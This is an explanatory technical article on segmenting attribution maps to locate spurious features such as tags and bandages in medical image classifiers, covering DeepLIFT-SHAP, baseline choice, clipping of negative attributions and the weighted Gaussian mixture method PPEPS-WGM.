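# Segmenting attribution maps to localise spurious features in image classifiers

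## Attribution maps, spurious features and the reason for segmenting a map

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "healthy" and "arthritic". An attribution map records how much each pixel of one picture raised or lowered one of those scores. Segmenting the map means grouping its pixels into a few regions, so that a person or another program can check what each region covers and whether the classifier ought to depend on it. The main use is to find spurious features, such as a hospital's letter tag on an X-ray or a bandage beside a mole, which are associated with one class in the training pictures but have nothing to do with the disease.

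### Core and spurious features

A core feature is part of what makes an image a member of its class, such as the narrowed gap between the bones in an X-ray of an arthritic knee. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define it in nearly the same way and add that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. A hospital tag and a bone spur are both pixel patterns that go with a label, and telling which is medically relevant takes medical knowledge. Papers on the subject also use the terms "shortcut" and "Clever Hans predictor", the latter after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

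Training gives a network no reason to prefer the core feature. It adjusts the network's weights until the labels come out right, and a bandage that nearly always means "benign" works as well for this as the lesion does. The network may even learn to use the bandage sooner. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network learns the spurious feature faster than the core one in the early stages. The problem stays hidden because engineers usually test a classifier on images held back from the same collection, where the tags or bandages appear in the same proportions. The shortcut keeps working until the classifier is used on images from elsewhere.

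In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that many groups were publishing at the time. The 408 positive chest X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis. The detectors did well on held-back images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Drawing both classes from one region of Spain did not solve the problem. Attribution maps for these detectors often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, which differed in style between the sources.

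Some of the shortcuts, such as the way the patient was positioned, held in both collections, so even the score at new hospitals may have overstated how well the detectors work. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines spurious features formally by splitting an image into two parts. One part is core if its distribution among images with a given label is the same in training and testing, and the other is spurious if its distribution changes. Under this definition, a medically meaningless feature that happens to persist across two hospitals is not spurious between them, though it is under Adebayo and colleagues' definition. Theirs is more useful for someone inspecting one region of one image, who has no sample of future images to compare.

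Spurious features also differ in whether they have a location in the image. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) separate well-localised objects, such as rulers and band-aids, from artefacts with no location, such as the slight shift in colour or brightness that comes with a different scanner. They also warn that an artefact can overlap the part of the image that matters. Segmenting a map suits a localised feature that is separate from the core one, and is much less useful for a colour cast.

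### What an attribution map contains

A classifier gives image x a score f(x) for the class in question. An attribution method assigns each pixel a number that is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. In many methods these numbers add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a reference image that represents the absence of evidence, such as an all-black image or an average of the training images. A heatmap shows the numbers as colours over the original image.

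*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys attribution methods, which fall into five main families. Gradient methods measure how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Path methods, of which integrated gradients is the standard one, add up those rates of change along a path from a reference picture to the real one. Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, under a rule that keeps the total constant. Shapley-based methods use a formula from game theory to give each pixel its average effect on the score over every order in which the pixels could be added. Perturbation methods cover, blur or replace parts of the picture and record how the score changes.

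The families overlap, partly because of limits on computation. The number of evaluations needed to calculate exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one. Methods for images therefore approximate the Shapley values, for instance with a backward pass through the network.

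Every attribution map depends on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which the score is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns one half to each input. With a reference of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the reference. Both results are valid, since each explains the same prediction relative to a different reference. Any segment drawn on an attribution map therefore also depends on the reference used to compute the map.

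### From a heatmap to segments

Suppose the heatmap of a knee X-ray is bright in one corner and fainter around the joint. A reader can see that the corner mattered, but can't tell from the colours how many separate features the score depended on or what share each contributed. A small bright spot may hold less total attribution than a wide dim patch. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that such a map shows which pixels are influential but not what they depict.

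Looking through more heatmaps is a poor way to find spurious features. Hinns and Martens cite a well-known photo collection in which about a fifth of the training pictures of horses carried a watermark, so most of the maps would show nothing odd. The feature may also appear in a different place in each image, in which case averaging the maps does not work. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) raises the further problem that when two features overlap in the image, as background texture and a colour cast do, a heatmap cannot show how much each one influenced the prediction. Segmenting the maps helps with the first two problems but not with overlapping features.

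Image segmentation divides a picture into regions by assigning each pixel to one of them. Hinns and Martens represent a segment as a name and a binary mask, a grid the same size as the picture with a 1 for every pixel inside the segment and a 0 for every pixel outside. The sum of the attributions under the mask is the segment's total contribution, and dividing that sum by the number of pixels in the segment gives its average strength. In a test on images of horses and zebras to which they had added watermarks, the watermark averaged 0.0135 per pixel, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. Each figure means little alone because it depends on the attribution method and the model, but comparing the watermark with the mane indicates that the classifier relied more heavily on the watermark than on the animal.

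A mask is useful for more than measurement. A doctor or a large vision-language model (LVLM, a model that takes images and text and answers in text) can identify what the mask covers, such as a letter tag. An experimenter can paint over those pixels and rerun the classifier to check whether it relies on them, since Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps sometimes highlight features the classifier does not rely on. An engineer who is satisfied that the segment is spurious can retrain the classifier with a penalty for depending on it.

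The simplest way to get regions is to use a fixed grid, which doesn't depend on the image or the attribution map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a method that ranks fixed blocks by their attribution and compares the rankings across a dataset. However, a grid may split a tag between blocks instead of enclosing it in one. The other methods differ in what they use to set region boundaries, such as the image's content or the attribution values.

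Suppose the knee X-ray has the joint in the middle and a letter R in the bottom left corner, as before, and the classifier has learned to score tagged knees as healthy. A program that segments the picture itself, by colour, edges or object recognition, might outline the thigh bone, the shin bone, the soft tissue, the dark surround and perhaps the letter. These content segments would be the same for any classifier, including one that doesn't depend on the tag. Evidence segments are based on where the attribution lies, regardless of object outlines. On this map, high values are concentrated on the letter and spread thinly over the joint, so one evidence segment would enclose the R and some of the dark film beside it, while others would cross the joint and include parts of both bones. Retraining the classifier on untagged images would move the evidence segments.

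In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) form evidence segments by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the positive attribution. They also tried the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, on knee X-rays, but SAM frequently put the tag and parts of the knee into a single segment. Anyone judging such a segment has to reject both or accept both. Evidence segments avoid this problem when the attribution falls in separate places, but their borders match no object and can be awkward to describe.

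### Three test cases

Koebler and colleagues tested their method on three datasets whose spurious features they already knew. The first, DecoyMNIST, comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). It adds a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade encodes the digit y as 255 − 25y, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so a 3 has a light grey square (180) and a 7 has a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the shade is random.

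On plain MNIST, Ross and colleagues' small network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. With the squares added, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. They show a test image of a 7 that the network classified as a 3 because of the shade of the corner square. The dataset is crude, but the exact pixels of the spurious feature are known, and researchers still use the dataset to check attribution methods. *H-Sets* (2026), for example, tested whether a new method would highlight the corner square even though the digit is the obvious object, and the method did.

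The second dataset consists of knee X-rays, 1,000 of them for training, which a network has to classify as showing either no osteoarthritis or moderate osteoarthritis. Koebler and colleagues added the tags themselves, placing an L or an R at the edge of the image. Half of the healthy training knees have a tag, compared with 2.5% of the arthritic ones. If the two classes are equal in size, 250 healthy knees and 12 or 13 arthritic knees are tagged, so a tagged knee is healthy about 95% of the time.

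The test set has 400 images, spread equally over the four combinations of class and tag. Researchers call these combinations groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier serves worst. An imaginary classifier that went by the tag and nothing else shows why one would want such a measure:

| Group | Training images, if classes are equal | Answer from the tag alone | Accuracy in the group |
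|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tag | 250 | healthy | 100% |
| Healthy, no tag | 250 | arthritic | 0% |
| Arthritic, tag | 12 or 13 | healthy | 0% |
| Arthritic, no tag | 487 or 488 | arthritic | 100% |

This classifier would be right on about 74% of the training images without using any information about knees. On the balanced test set, its average accuracy would drop to 50%, which looks like guessing. Only the accuracy for each group would show that its rule fails completely on half of the groups.

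The real network, a ResNet-50 (a widely used design for image classification), did somewhat better than that. Koebler and colleagues report an average accuracy of 58.75% over the four groups and 3% in the worst group, the arthritic knees with a tag. Each group has 100 test images, so the network recognised 3 of these arthritic knees and classified 97 as healthy. The other three groups must then average about 77%, so the network had presumably also learned something about joints, but the tag overrode it. DecoyMNIST doesn't need this breakdown because every image has a square, so ordinary test accuracy is enough to expose the shortcut.

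The third dataset comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and shows benign and malignant skin lesions, some with coloured bandages nearby. Unlike the other two spurious features, the bandages were already in the original training images. The training set has 1,800 images per class. Half of the benign images show a bandage, but only ten of the malignant ones do. Since 900 of the 910 images with a bandage are benign, a bandage is an even stronger sign of "benign" than a tag is of "healthy". Attribution maps have also shown other networks relying on similar features. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), maps for one subset of benign ISIC images concentrated on the coloured marking around the lesion, with little attribution on the lesion itself.

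Malignant lesions with bandages are so scarce that Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, had to make their own test images by cutting bandages out of unused photographs and pasting them next to tumours. These lesions were again the group at risk for Koebler and colleagues' original network, which had an average accuracy of 74% over the groups and a worst-group accuracy of 23%. This error is dangerous because patients whose tumour lies beside a bandage are the most likely to be told that it is harmless.

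## Turning signed attributions into a distribution of positive evidence

Koebler and colleagues call their method for forming evidence segments Positive Predictive Effect Probabilistic Segmentation via Weighted Gaussian Mixtures, or PPEPS-WGM. It requires a non-negative weight for every pixel, with the weights summing to 1. An attribution map has negative values and does not sum to 1, so producing the weights takes four steps: choosing a score to explain, computing the signed attributions, setting the negative ones to zero, and dividing by the total. Setting the negative attributions to zero causes the most trouble, because it happens before any values are added up.

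### Choosing the score

The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. PPEPS-WGM explains the logit of the target class. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example of the problem with explaining the probability instead. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂, both inputs have a reference value of 0, and the probability at the reference is 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is practically 1 and the attribution to x₁ is the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still practically 1 and each input's attribution is 0.25, so the attribution to x₁ has halved even though x₁ adds twice as much to the logit.

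The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a patch of pixels that adds 2 to both the "healthy" and "arthritic" logits has no effect on the diagnosis. On a map for the "healthy" logit alone, however, the patch looks like evidence for "healthy". Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting each pixel's average attribution over all classes from its attribution for the class being explained. With two classes, this leaves half the difference between the two attributions, which is 0 for this patch. Koebler and colleagues explain the logit without this correction, so their positive attribution may include pixels that raised both logits.

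### DeepLIFT-SHAP and local accuracy

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the image and a reference image through the network, then works backwards to divide the difference in score among the pixels. At each non-linear unit, its Rescale rule replaces the slope used in an ordinary gradient calculation with the change in the unit's output between the two images divided by the change in its input.

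The ratio helps when a unit has reached its limit. Suppose a unit adds two inputs but cannot go above 1, and both inputs are 1. Changing either input slightly doesn't affect the output, so a gradient map is blank. Removing one input at a time doesn't affect the output either. With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives each input an attribution of 0.5. The same situation arises when an X-ray has two tags and either would be enough for the network's prediction.

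DeepLIFT-SHAP replaces the single reference with a background sample. Captum's *DeepLiftShap*, the implementation that Koebler and colleagues used, computes a DeepLIFT map against each background image and averages the maps:

Φᵢ(x) = (1/K) Σₖ φᵢ(x, xₖ)

Here φᵢ(x, xₖ) is the attribution of pixel i when xₖ is the reference, and K is the number of background images. Koebler and colleagues used 25, drawn at random from the training set. The averaged values satisfy a property called local accuracy:

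Σᵢ Φᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The attributions add up to the image's logit minus the expected logit, which in practice is the mean over the background sample. If the image's logit is 6 and the mean logit of the 25 background images is 1, the attributions add up to 5. This justifies treating the sum over a segment as that segment's contribution. A colour image has three attributions per pixel, and adding them with their signs preserves the total.

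### Where the values are only approximate

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. The paper also shows that DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values if the input features are independent and the network is linear. A ResNet-50 applied to X-rays meets neither condition, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and the network is nonlinear.

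Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, show that averaging over many backgrounds is the right way to combine single-reference Shapley values. The Rescale rule only approximates these values, so the average is biased too. Chen et al. accept the bias because the method is much faster, and consider it better suited to debugging than to high-stakes decisions.

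The bias can affect where a segment falls. Suppose a unit outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 3 and 2 and a reference of 0 for both. The output is 2, and the Shapley values are 1 and 1, since both inputs are needed for a nonzero output. The Rescale rule gives 0 to the first input and 2 to the second. If such a unit detected the letter R by requiring both a straight stroke and a curve, the rule would give all the attribution to whichever part had the weaker signal, and an evidence segment might cover only half the letter. Shrikumar and colleagues devised another rule, RevealCancel, that splits the credit equally in this case, but Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists only the Rescale rule as supported.

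Both ways of dividing the credit add up to 2, so local accuracy can't be used to choose between them. For each pair of image and background, Captum can report the difference between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in score. A large difference means the calculation went wrong, but a small one doesn't show that the right pixels got the credit.

The extra averaging doesn't always improve the attributions, either. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compared DeepLIFT-SHAP with single-reference DeepLIFT on several quality measures. By most measures, DeepLIFT-SHAP did better on 60–80% of the photographs from ImageNet, but on MNIST, plain DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure. This is a reason to check the attribution method on each dataset, especially DecoyMNIST, which is built from MNIST.

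### How the baseline can hide a feature

The reference image, or baseline, can make a feature disappear from the attribution map. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi et al., 2019) explains this using integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. With a black baseline, this difference is 0 for a black pixel, so the pixel gets zero attribution however much the classifier depends on it. In the paper's example, a photograph of a black beetle, the attribution goes to bright pixels in the background and the middle of the beetle gets none.

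DeepLIFT has the same factor. In DecoyMNIST the square for a 9 has a shade of 30 and the square for a 0 has 255, so the first differs from a black reference by only about an eighth as much as the second. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a network trained on small colour photographs. Dark pixels received little attribution with an all-black baseline, but a large share when 1,000 random training images served as baselines. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that in medical images a standard baseline may match the brightness of diseased tissue, and argues for counterfactual baselines, which are versions of the image altered so that the classifier no longer finds the class.

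With training images as the background, a pixel gets zero for this reason only if it has the same value in all of them. But the background then contains the spurious feature too. If the knee classes are equal in size, about 26% of the training images have a tag, so a sample of 25 would have six or seven. Suppose a tag always adds 4 to the "healthy" logit and all tags are in the same place. The tag's attribution is then 4 relative to an untagged background image and 0 relative to a tagged one, which averages to about 3. A random sample could easily have as few as two tagged images or as many as eleven, so the average could be anywhere from 3.7 to 2.2. An untagged knee may even get attribution in its empty corner, because some of the background images have a tag there.

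At the extreme, a background of only tagged knees would hide the tag altogether. Chen and colleagues use this effect on purpose. When they explained a mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man against other older men instead of the general population, the contribution of his sex disappeared. That background suits a question about differences among older men, but someone looking for unknown shortcuts can't choose a background so precisely.

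Kapishnikov and colleagues object to random baselines because the map changes from run to run. They average over one black and one white baseline, so that a pixel's distances from the two always add up to 1 and no shade is at a disadvantage. Their own results are inconclusive. They blurred images, restored the pixels that each method ranked highest, and measured how well the classifier recovered. On a ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 0.515 with a black baseline, 0.575 with black and white, and 0.623 with four random baselines. On a second network, the last two scored nearly the same, 0.601 and 0.595. For PPEPS-WGM, the simplest precaution would be to recompute the map with a different background sample and see whether the same regions stand out.

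### Keeping the positive part

Once the signed map is ready, Koebler and colleagues set every negative value to zero, add up what remains and divide by the total:

Φᵢ⁺(x) = max{Φᵢ(x), 0}

Z⁺(x) = Σᵢ Φᵢ⁺(x)

pᵢ(x) = Φᵢ⁺(x) / Z⁺(x)

The values pᵢ add up to 1 and form a probability distribution over the pixels. Koebler and colleagues interpret pᵢ as the probability that a randomly chosen unit of positive effect on the logit lies at pixel i. If the values for a tag's pixels add up to 0.3, the tag holds 30% of the positive effect on the logit. This does not mean that the network is 30% dependent on the tag, or that removing the tag would lower the logit by 30%.

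Dividing by Z⁺ also removes the scale of the attributions. Two images whose positive attributions total 20 and 0.2 can have the same distribution, even though the network's output barely moved for the second. Comparing segments across images therefore requires Z⁺ as well as p.

Koebler and colleagues drop the negative values because they regard a spurious feature as one that falsely raises the score of the given prediction. The mixture model also requires non-negative weights. Dropping negative values works well for a healthy knee with a tag, since the tag raises the "healthy" logit and stays in the map.

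A tag is harder to detect on an arthritic knee. In the map for the true class, the tag is likely to have negative attribution because it counts against arthritis, so clipping deletes it. The original network nearly always got these images wrong. The tag may reappear in a map for "healthy", the class that the network chose. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe the same effect in a picture of a cat and a dog. Adding the dog lowers the "cat" score from 1.0 to 0.6, so the dog's region has a total attribution of −0.4 in a map for "cat". Making a second map for the competing class, or segmenting the negative part separately, would recover such evidence but would leave more segments to judge.

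The stage at which negative values are dropped also matters. Guided backpropagation, an older attribution method, discards negative gradients at every layer on the way back to the image. Shrikumar and colleagues suspect that this is why it was poor at distinguishing digit classes in their MNIST test. PPEPS-WGM clips only the finished map, so the positive values are unaffected.

### Noise that no longer cancels

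Clipping before adding is the main weakness of the procedure. Consider an invented image with three regions of four pixels each:

| Region | Attributions | Positive sum | Positive share | Net sum | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | +3, +2, +1, 0 | 6 | 30% | 6 | 60% |
| Textured background | +5, −5, +4, −4 | 9 | 45% | 0 | 0% |
| Joint | +2, +2, +1, −1 | 5 | 25% | 4 | 40% |

The background had no net effect on the logit, but it has the largest share of the positive distribution. The tag contributed more than the joint and the background together, but its share falls from 60% to 30%. Local accuracy is also lost, because the positive attributions add up to 20 while the logit is only 10 above its expected value.

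Real maps contain values that alternate like this. Gevaert and colleagues note that DeepLIFT-SHAP, like other methods based on modified gradients, tends to produce very granular maps. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that noisy areas with high values at individual pixels often add up to nearly zero. They also constructed two-pixel images in which both pixels mattered equally. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel zero, depending on how the function behaved far from the image, but the two attributions always added up to 1. This is a good reason to trust the total for a region more than the value at any one pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore add up the signed values in each region first, and Hinns and Martens average them in their segment tables.

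The problem grows with the size of the noisy area. Suppose 40,000 background pixels have independent, normally distributed attributions centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Their signed total will typically be about 0.2 away from zero, but the positive ones alone add up to about 16. A tag of 200 pixels at +0.02 each totals 4. Leaving the joint aside, the tag gets only 20% of the positive distribution, even though each of its pixels is 20 times as strong as the typical noise. The tag is still the densest spot on the map, so a method that looks for concentrations may find it, but would badly understate its share.

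Koebler and colleagues' ablations vary the LVLM, the choice of images, the segmentation method and the number of segments, but not the order of clipping and adding, so the remedies for PPEPS-WGM rest on reasoning rather than experiments. One remedy is to add up the signed values in small patches and then clip the patch totals. With two-pixel patches, the clipped totals in the example are 5 and 1 for the tag, 0 and 0 for the background, and 4 and 0 for the joint, which restores the shares of 60%, 0% and 40%.

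That result depends on where the patches begin. If the three regions lie in a row and the patches start one pixel later, one patch combines the last pixel of the tag with the first pixel of the background. Its total is 5, so it holds 36% of the positive distribution, yet it lies fully in neither region. Smoothing the signed map, so that each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, avoids a fixed grid but still mixes values at the borders. It could also erase a small tag surrounded by negative attribution. The window should be wider than the scale of the noise and narrower than the smallest feature of interest. For a 4 × 4 decoy square, few widths may meet both conditions.

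Another option is to reduce the noise when computing the map. Captum can add random noise to the image several times and average the resulting maps, which smooths over slightly different inputs instead of neighbouring pixels. The average has to keep the signs, so averaging squared attributions would not help. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) changes the path from the baseline to the image so that the least important pixels appear first, and shows an example with less noise outside the object.

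Gevaert and colleagues provide some indirect support for working with patches. They tested attribution maps by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether the change in score matched the sum of the attributions. When they removed whole segments instead, the measurements had a much higher signal-to-noise ratio on 224 × 224 images. The support is indirect because they were testing a way to score attribution maps, and they took their segments from the image. It is not known whether adding attributions before clipping would give PPEPS-WGM better segments, but this would be easy to test on DecoyMNIST.

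## Grouping the evidence with a weighted Gaussian mixture

Once every pixel has its share pᵢ of the positive attribution, PPEPS-WGM groups the pixels by where those shares are concentrated. It approximates their distribution over the image with a sum of J two-dimensional bell curves, or Gaussians, and assigns each pixel to one of them. The user chooses J, the number of segments, in advance.

### The model and the algorithm

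Koebler and colleagues describe each pixel only by its position. For a pixel in row uᵢ and column vᵢ of an image with H rows and W columns, counting from 0, the coordinates are

zᵢ = ((uᵢ + ½)/H, (vᵢ + ½)/W)

The features are the pixel centres, scaled so that the whole image fits in a unit square. In a 224 × 224 X-ray, neighbouring pixels are about 0.0045 apart. The algorithm could also use other features, such as colour, but Koebler and colleagues leave them out, so two different X-rays with the same attribution map would get the same segments.

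Each component j of the mixture has a mean μⱼ, which is its centre, and a covariance matrix Cⱼ, which sets its width, elongation and tilt. It also has a mixing weight πⱼ. The mixing weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The density of the mixture at position z is

f(z) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(z | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where N is the Gaussian density, which is highest at the mean and falls off in elliptical contours. The best parameters are those that maximise the weighted log-likelihood:

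L = Σᵢ wᵢ log f(zᵢ), with wᵢ = M pᵢ

Here M is the number of pixels. A pixel with a lot of attribution has a large weight, so L is high only if the mixture has high density where the attribution is concentrated. The factor M makes the average weight 1. It doesn't change which parameters maximise L, but it does affect some ways of choosing J.

No formula gives the best parameters directly, so the usual approach is expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that improves a starting guess in rounds. The first step of each round computes the responsibilities:

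rᵢⱼ = πⱼ N(zᵢ | μⱼ, Cⱼ) / f(zᵢ)

The responsibility rᵢⱼ is the probability, under the current parameters, that pixel i belongs to component j. For each pixel, the responsibilities add up to 1. The second step re-estimates the parameters, counting pixel i towards component j with weight wᵢrᵢⱼ. Farinhas, Martins and Aguiar (2021), in *Multimodal Continuous Visual Attention Mechanisms*, write out all three updates for the same kind of problem, in which the weights show how strongly a question-answering network attends to each part of a picture. With pᵢ as the weights, the updates are

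πⱼ ← Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ

μⱼ ← (1/πⱼ) Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ zᵢ

Cⱼ ← (1/πⱼ) Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ (zᵢ − μⱼ)(zᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ

The new mean is a weighted average of pixel positions, and the new covariance is a weighted average of squared deviations from that mean. *Training Gaussian Mixture Models at Scale via Coresets* (2017) obtains updates of this kind by setting the derivatives of the weighted log-likelihood to zero. The two steps alternate until L stops rising. PPEPS-WGM then assigns each pixel to the component with the highest responsibility for it:

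segment(i) = argmaxⱼ rᵢⱼ

Attribution is used only in the second step, so a pixel with high attribution and one with none have nearly the same responsibilities if their positions are nearly the same. *Modeling State-Conditional Observation Distribution using Weighted Stereo Samples* (2015) justifies this by treating a point's weight as the number of copies of that point. Extra copies make the point count for more in the averages but don't change which component it probably belongs to.

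In *Gaussian Mixture Estimation from Weighted Samples*, Hanebeck and Frisch (2021) turn the same idea into a test that any weighted algorithm should pass. Replacing one point with two at the same position, each with half the weight, should not change the result. The updates above pass this test. Hanebeck and Frisch also tried them on evenly spaced points weighted by a known mixture density, an arrangement much like a grid of pixels. The algorithm recovered the true parameters in about 15 rounds when the two components were well separated, and in many more when they overlapped.

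### Why a mixing weight is a share of attribution

The formula for πⱼ follows from the requirement that the mixing weights add up to 1. In the second step of a round the responsibilities are constants, and the only part of the objective that contains the mixing weights is

Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ log πⱼ

Adding the term λ(Σⱼ πⱼ − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to πⱼ to zero gives

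(1/πⱼ) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢⱼ + λ = 0, so πⱼ = −(1/λ) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢⱼ

Now add up this equation over all the components. The left side is 1. On the right, the responsibilities for each pixel add up to 1, which leaves −(1/λ) Σᵢ wᵢ. The weights total M, so λ = −M, and therefore

πⱼ = (1/M) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ

The last sum divides each pixel's share of the positive attribution among the components in proportion to their responsibilities, then adds up the portions assigned to component j. If a component centred on a hospital tag has a mixing weight of 0.3, it accounts for 30% of the positive attribution in the image. Like pᵢ, this figure includes clipped noise.

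### An example with five pixels

A one-dimensional image with five pixels is small enough to work through by hand. The pixels lie at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose there are two components, which start with means of 0.2 and 0.8, standard deviations of 0.2 and equal mixing weights. The first round then begins with these responsibilities:

| Position | Share of attribution | Responsibility of component 1 | Contribution to component 1 | Contribution to component 2 |
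|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.989 | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.198 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.002 | less than 0.001 | nearly 0.2 |

The contributions to component 1 add up to 0.599, which is its new mixing weight. Its new mean is 0.153, and its standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.067. The mean of component 2 moves to 0.843. With narrower components, the responsibilities become almost exactly 0 or 1, so after one more round the means settle at 0.15 and 0.85 and the standard deviations at 0.05. The mixing weights settle at 0.6 and 0.4, and the first matches the 60% of the attribution that the pixels on the left hold.

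The pixel at 0.5 has no attribution, so it did not affect these values, but it still needs a segment. It lies 0.35, or seven standard deviations, from both means. The two Gaussians therefore have the same density there, and the mixing weights alone determine the responsibilities, which are 0.6 and 0.4. The pixel joins the first segment. The border between the segments is at about 0.501, so a blank pixel at 0.51 would have joined the second.

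The mixing weights have this meaning only because of how the algorithm uses the attribution. *EM Algorithms for Weighted-Data Clustering with Application to Audio-Visual Scene Analysis* (Gebru, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, 2015) treats a point's weight as its precision, dividing the covariance by that weight, and updates the mixing weight as a plain average of the responsibilities. The point weights must be positive, so the pixel at 0.5 would drop out. Each component would then have two of the remaining four pixels, so both mixing weights would be 0.5 regardless of how much attribution the pixels hold.

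This scheme fails Hanebeck and Frisch's splitting check, and in their tests it estimated standard deviations unreliably even for well-separated components. The criticism is partly about what a weight means. Gebru and colleagues use weights to express how reliable or relevant each observation is, and a precise measurement isn't the same as a repeated one. Attribution, however, adds up over pixels, so treating it as a number of copies makes more sense for PPEPS-WGM.

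### Segments without evidence

As the pixel at 0.5 illustrates, PPEPS-WGM assigns every pixel in the image to a segment because it has no class for pixels without evidence. Gebru and colleagues point out that responsibilities indicate which centre is closest but not whether any centre is close. The blank film between a tag and a knee joint is therefore assigned to one segment or the other. If the judge labels the tag's segment spurious, the correction mask also covers any blank film and bone on the tag's side of the border.

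The density f(z) contains the missing information. In the example, it is about 2.9 at the pixel at 0.1 but less than a billionth at the pixel at 0.5. A user could leave pixels below some density unassigned, although Koebler and colleagues did not try this. *From Explanations to Segmentation* (2022) instead uses a mixture to separate damaged areas from the background in an attribution map. It smooths the map with a 5 × 5 averaging filter, then keeps the pixels that have more than a 50% chance of belonging to the relevant class. That mixture provides a background class but doesn't separate one relevant region from another. The two methods could be combined by removing the background first and then fitting Gaussians to the positions of the remaining pixels, but this is also untested.

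### The shapes that Gaussians allow

The border between segments a and b lies where πₐN(z | μₐ, Cₐ) = π_b N(z | μ_b, C_b). Taking logarithms turns each side into a constant minus half a squared distance, which is quadratic in the two coordinates. The border is therefore an ellipse, a parabola, a hyperbola or, if the covariances are equal, a straight line. These curves are too simple to follow the outline of a letter or the edge of a bone.

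How loosely a segment fits a feature depends on the other components as well as on the feature. In an invented knee X-ray 224 pixels wide, 30% of the positive attribution is spread evenly over a square tag about 15.5 pixels across. A component centred on the tag has a standard deviation of about 4.5 pixels. The other 70% belongs to a round component over the joint, with a standard deviation of about 34 pixels and a centre half an image width from the tag. The formula for the border gives a circle around the tag with a radius of 19 pixels, so the tag's segment has nearly five times the area of the tag. Everything outside the circle belongs to the joint's segment, including the corner of the film beyond the tag.

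A narrow component can also split a broad component's segment into two separate areas. If a ruler crosses the whole picture, the component along the ruler may have the highest responsibility in a strip from edge to edge, while the skin on both sides may belong to a single segment. Anyone judging that segment then has to give a single verdict for both areas.

Rings, such as attribution along the border of a mole, are harder to represent. The mean of a single Gaussian fitted to the ring is in the middle of the mole, where there is no attribution. Several Gaussians fit better by dividing the ring into arcs, but then a single feature becomes several segments. PPEPS-WGM may also split a straight feature, such as a ruler, if it has more components than it needs. One elongated Gaussian covers a ruler well, but two overlapping ones approximate an evenly bright bar slightly better and so give a higher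 likelihood.

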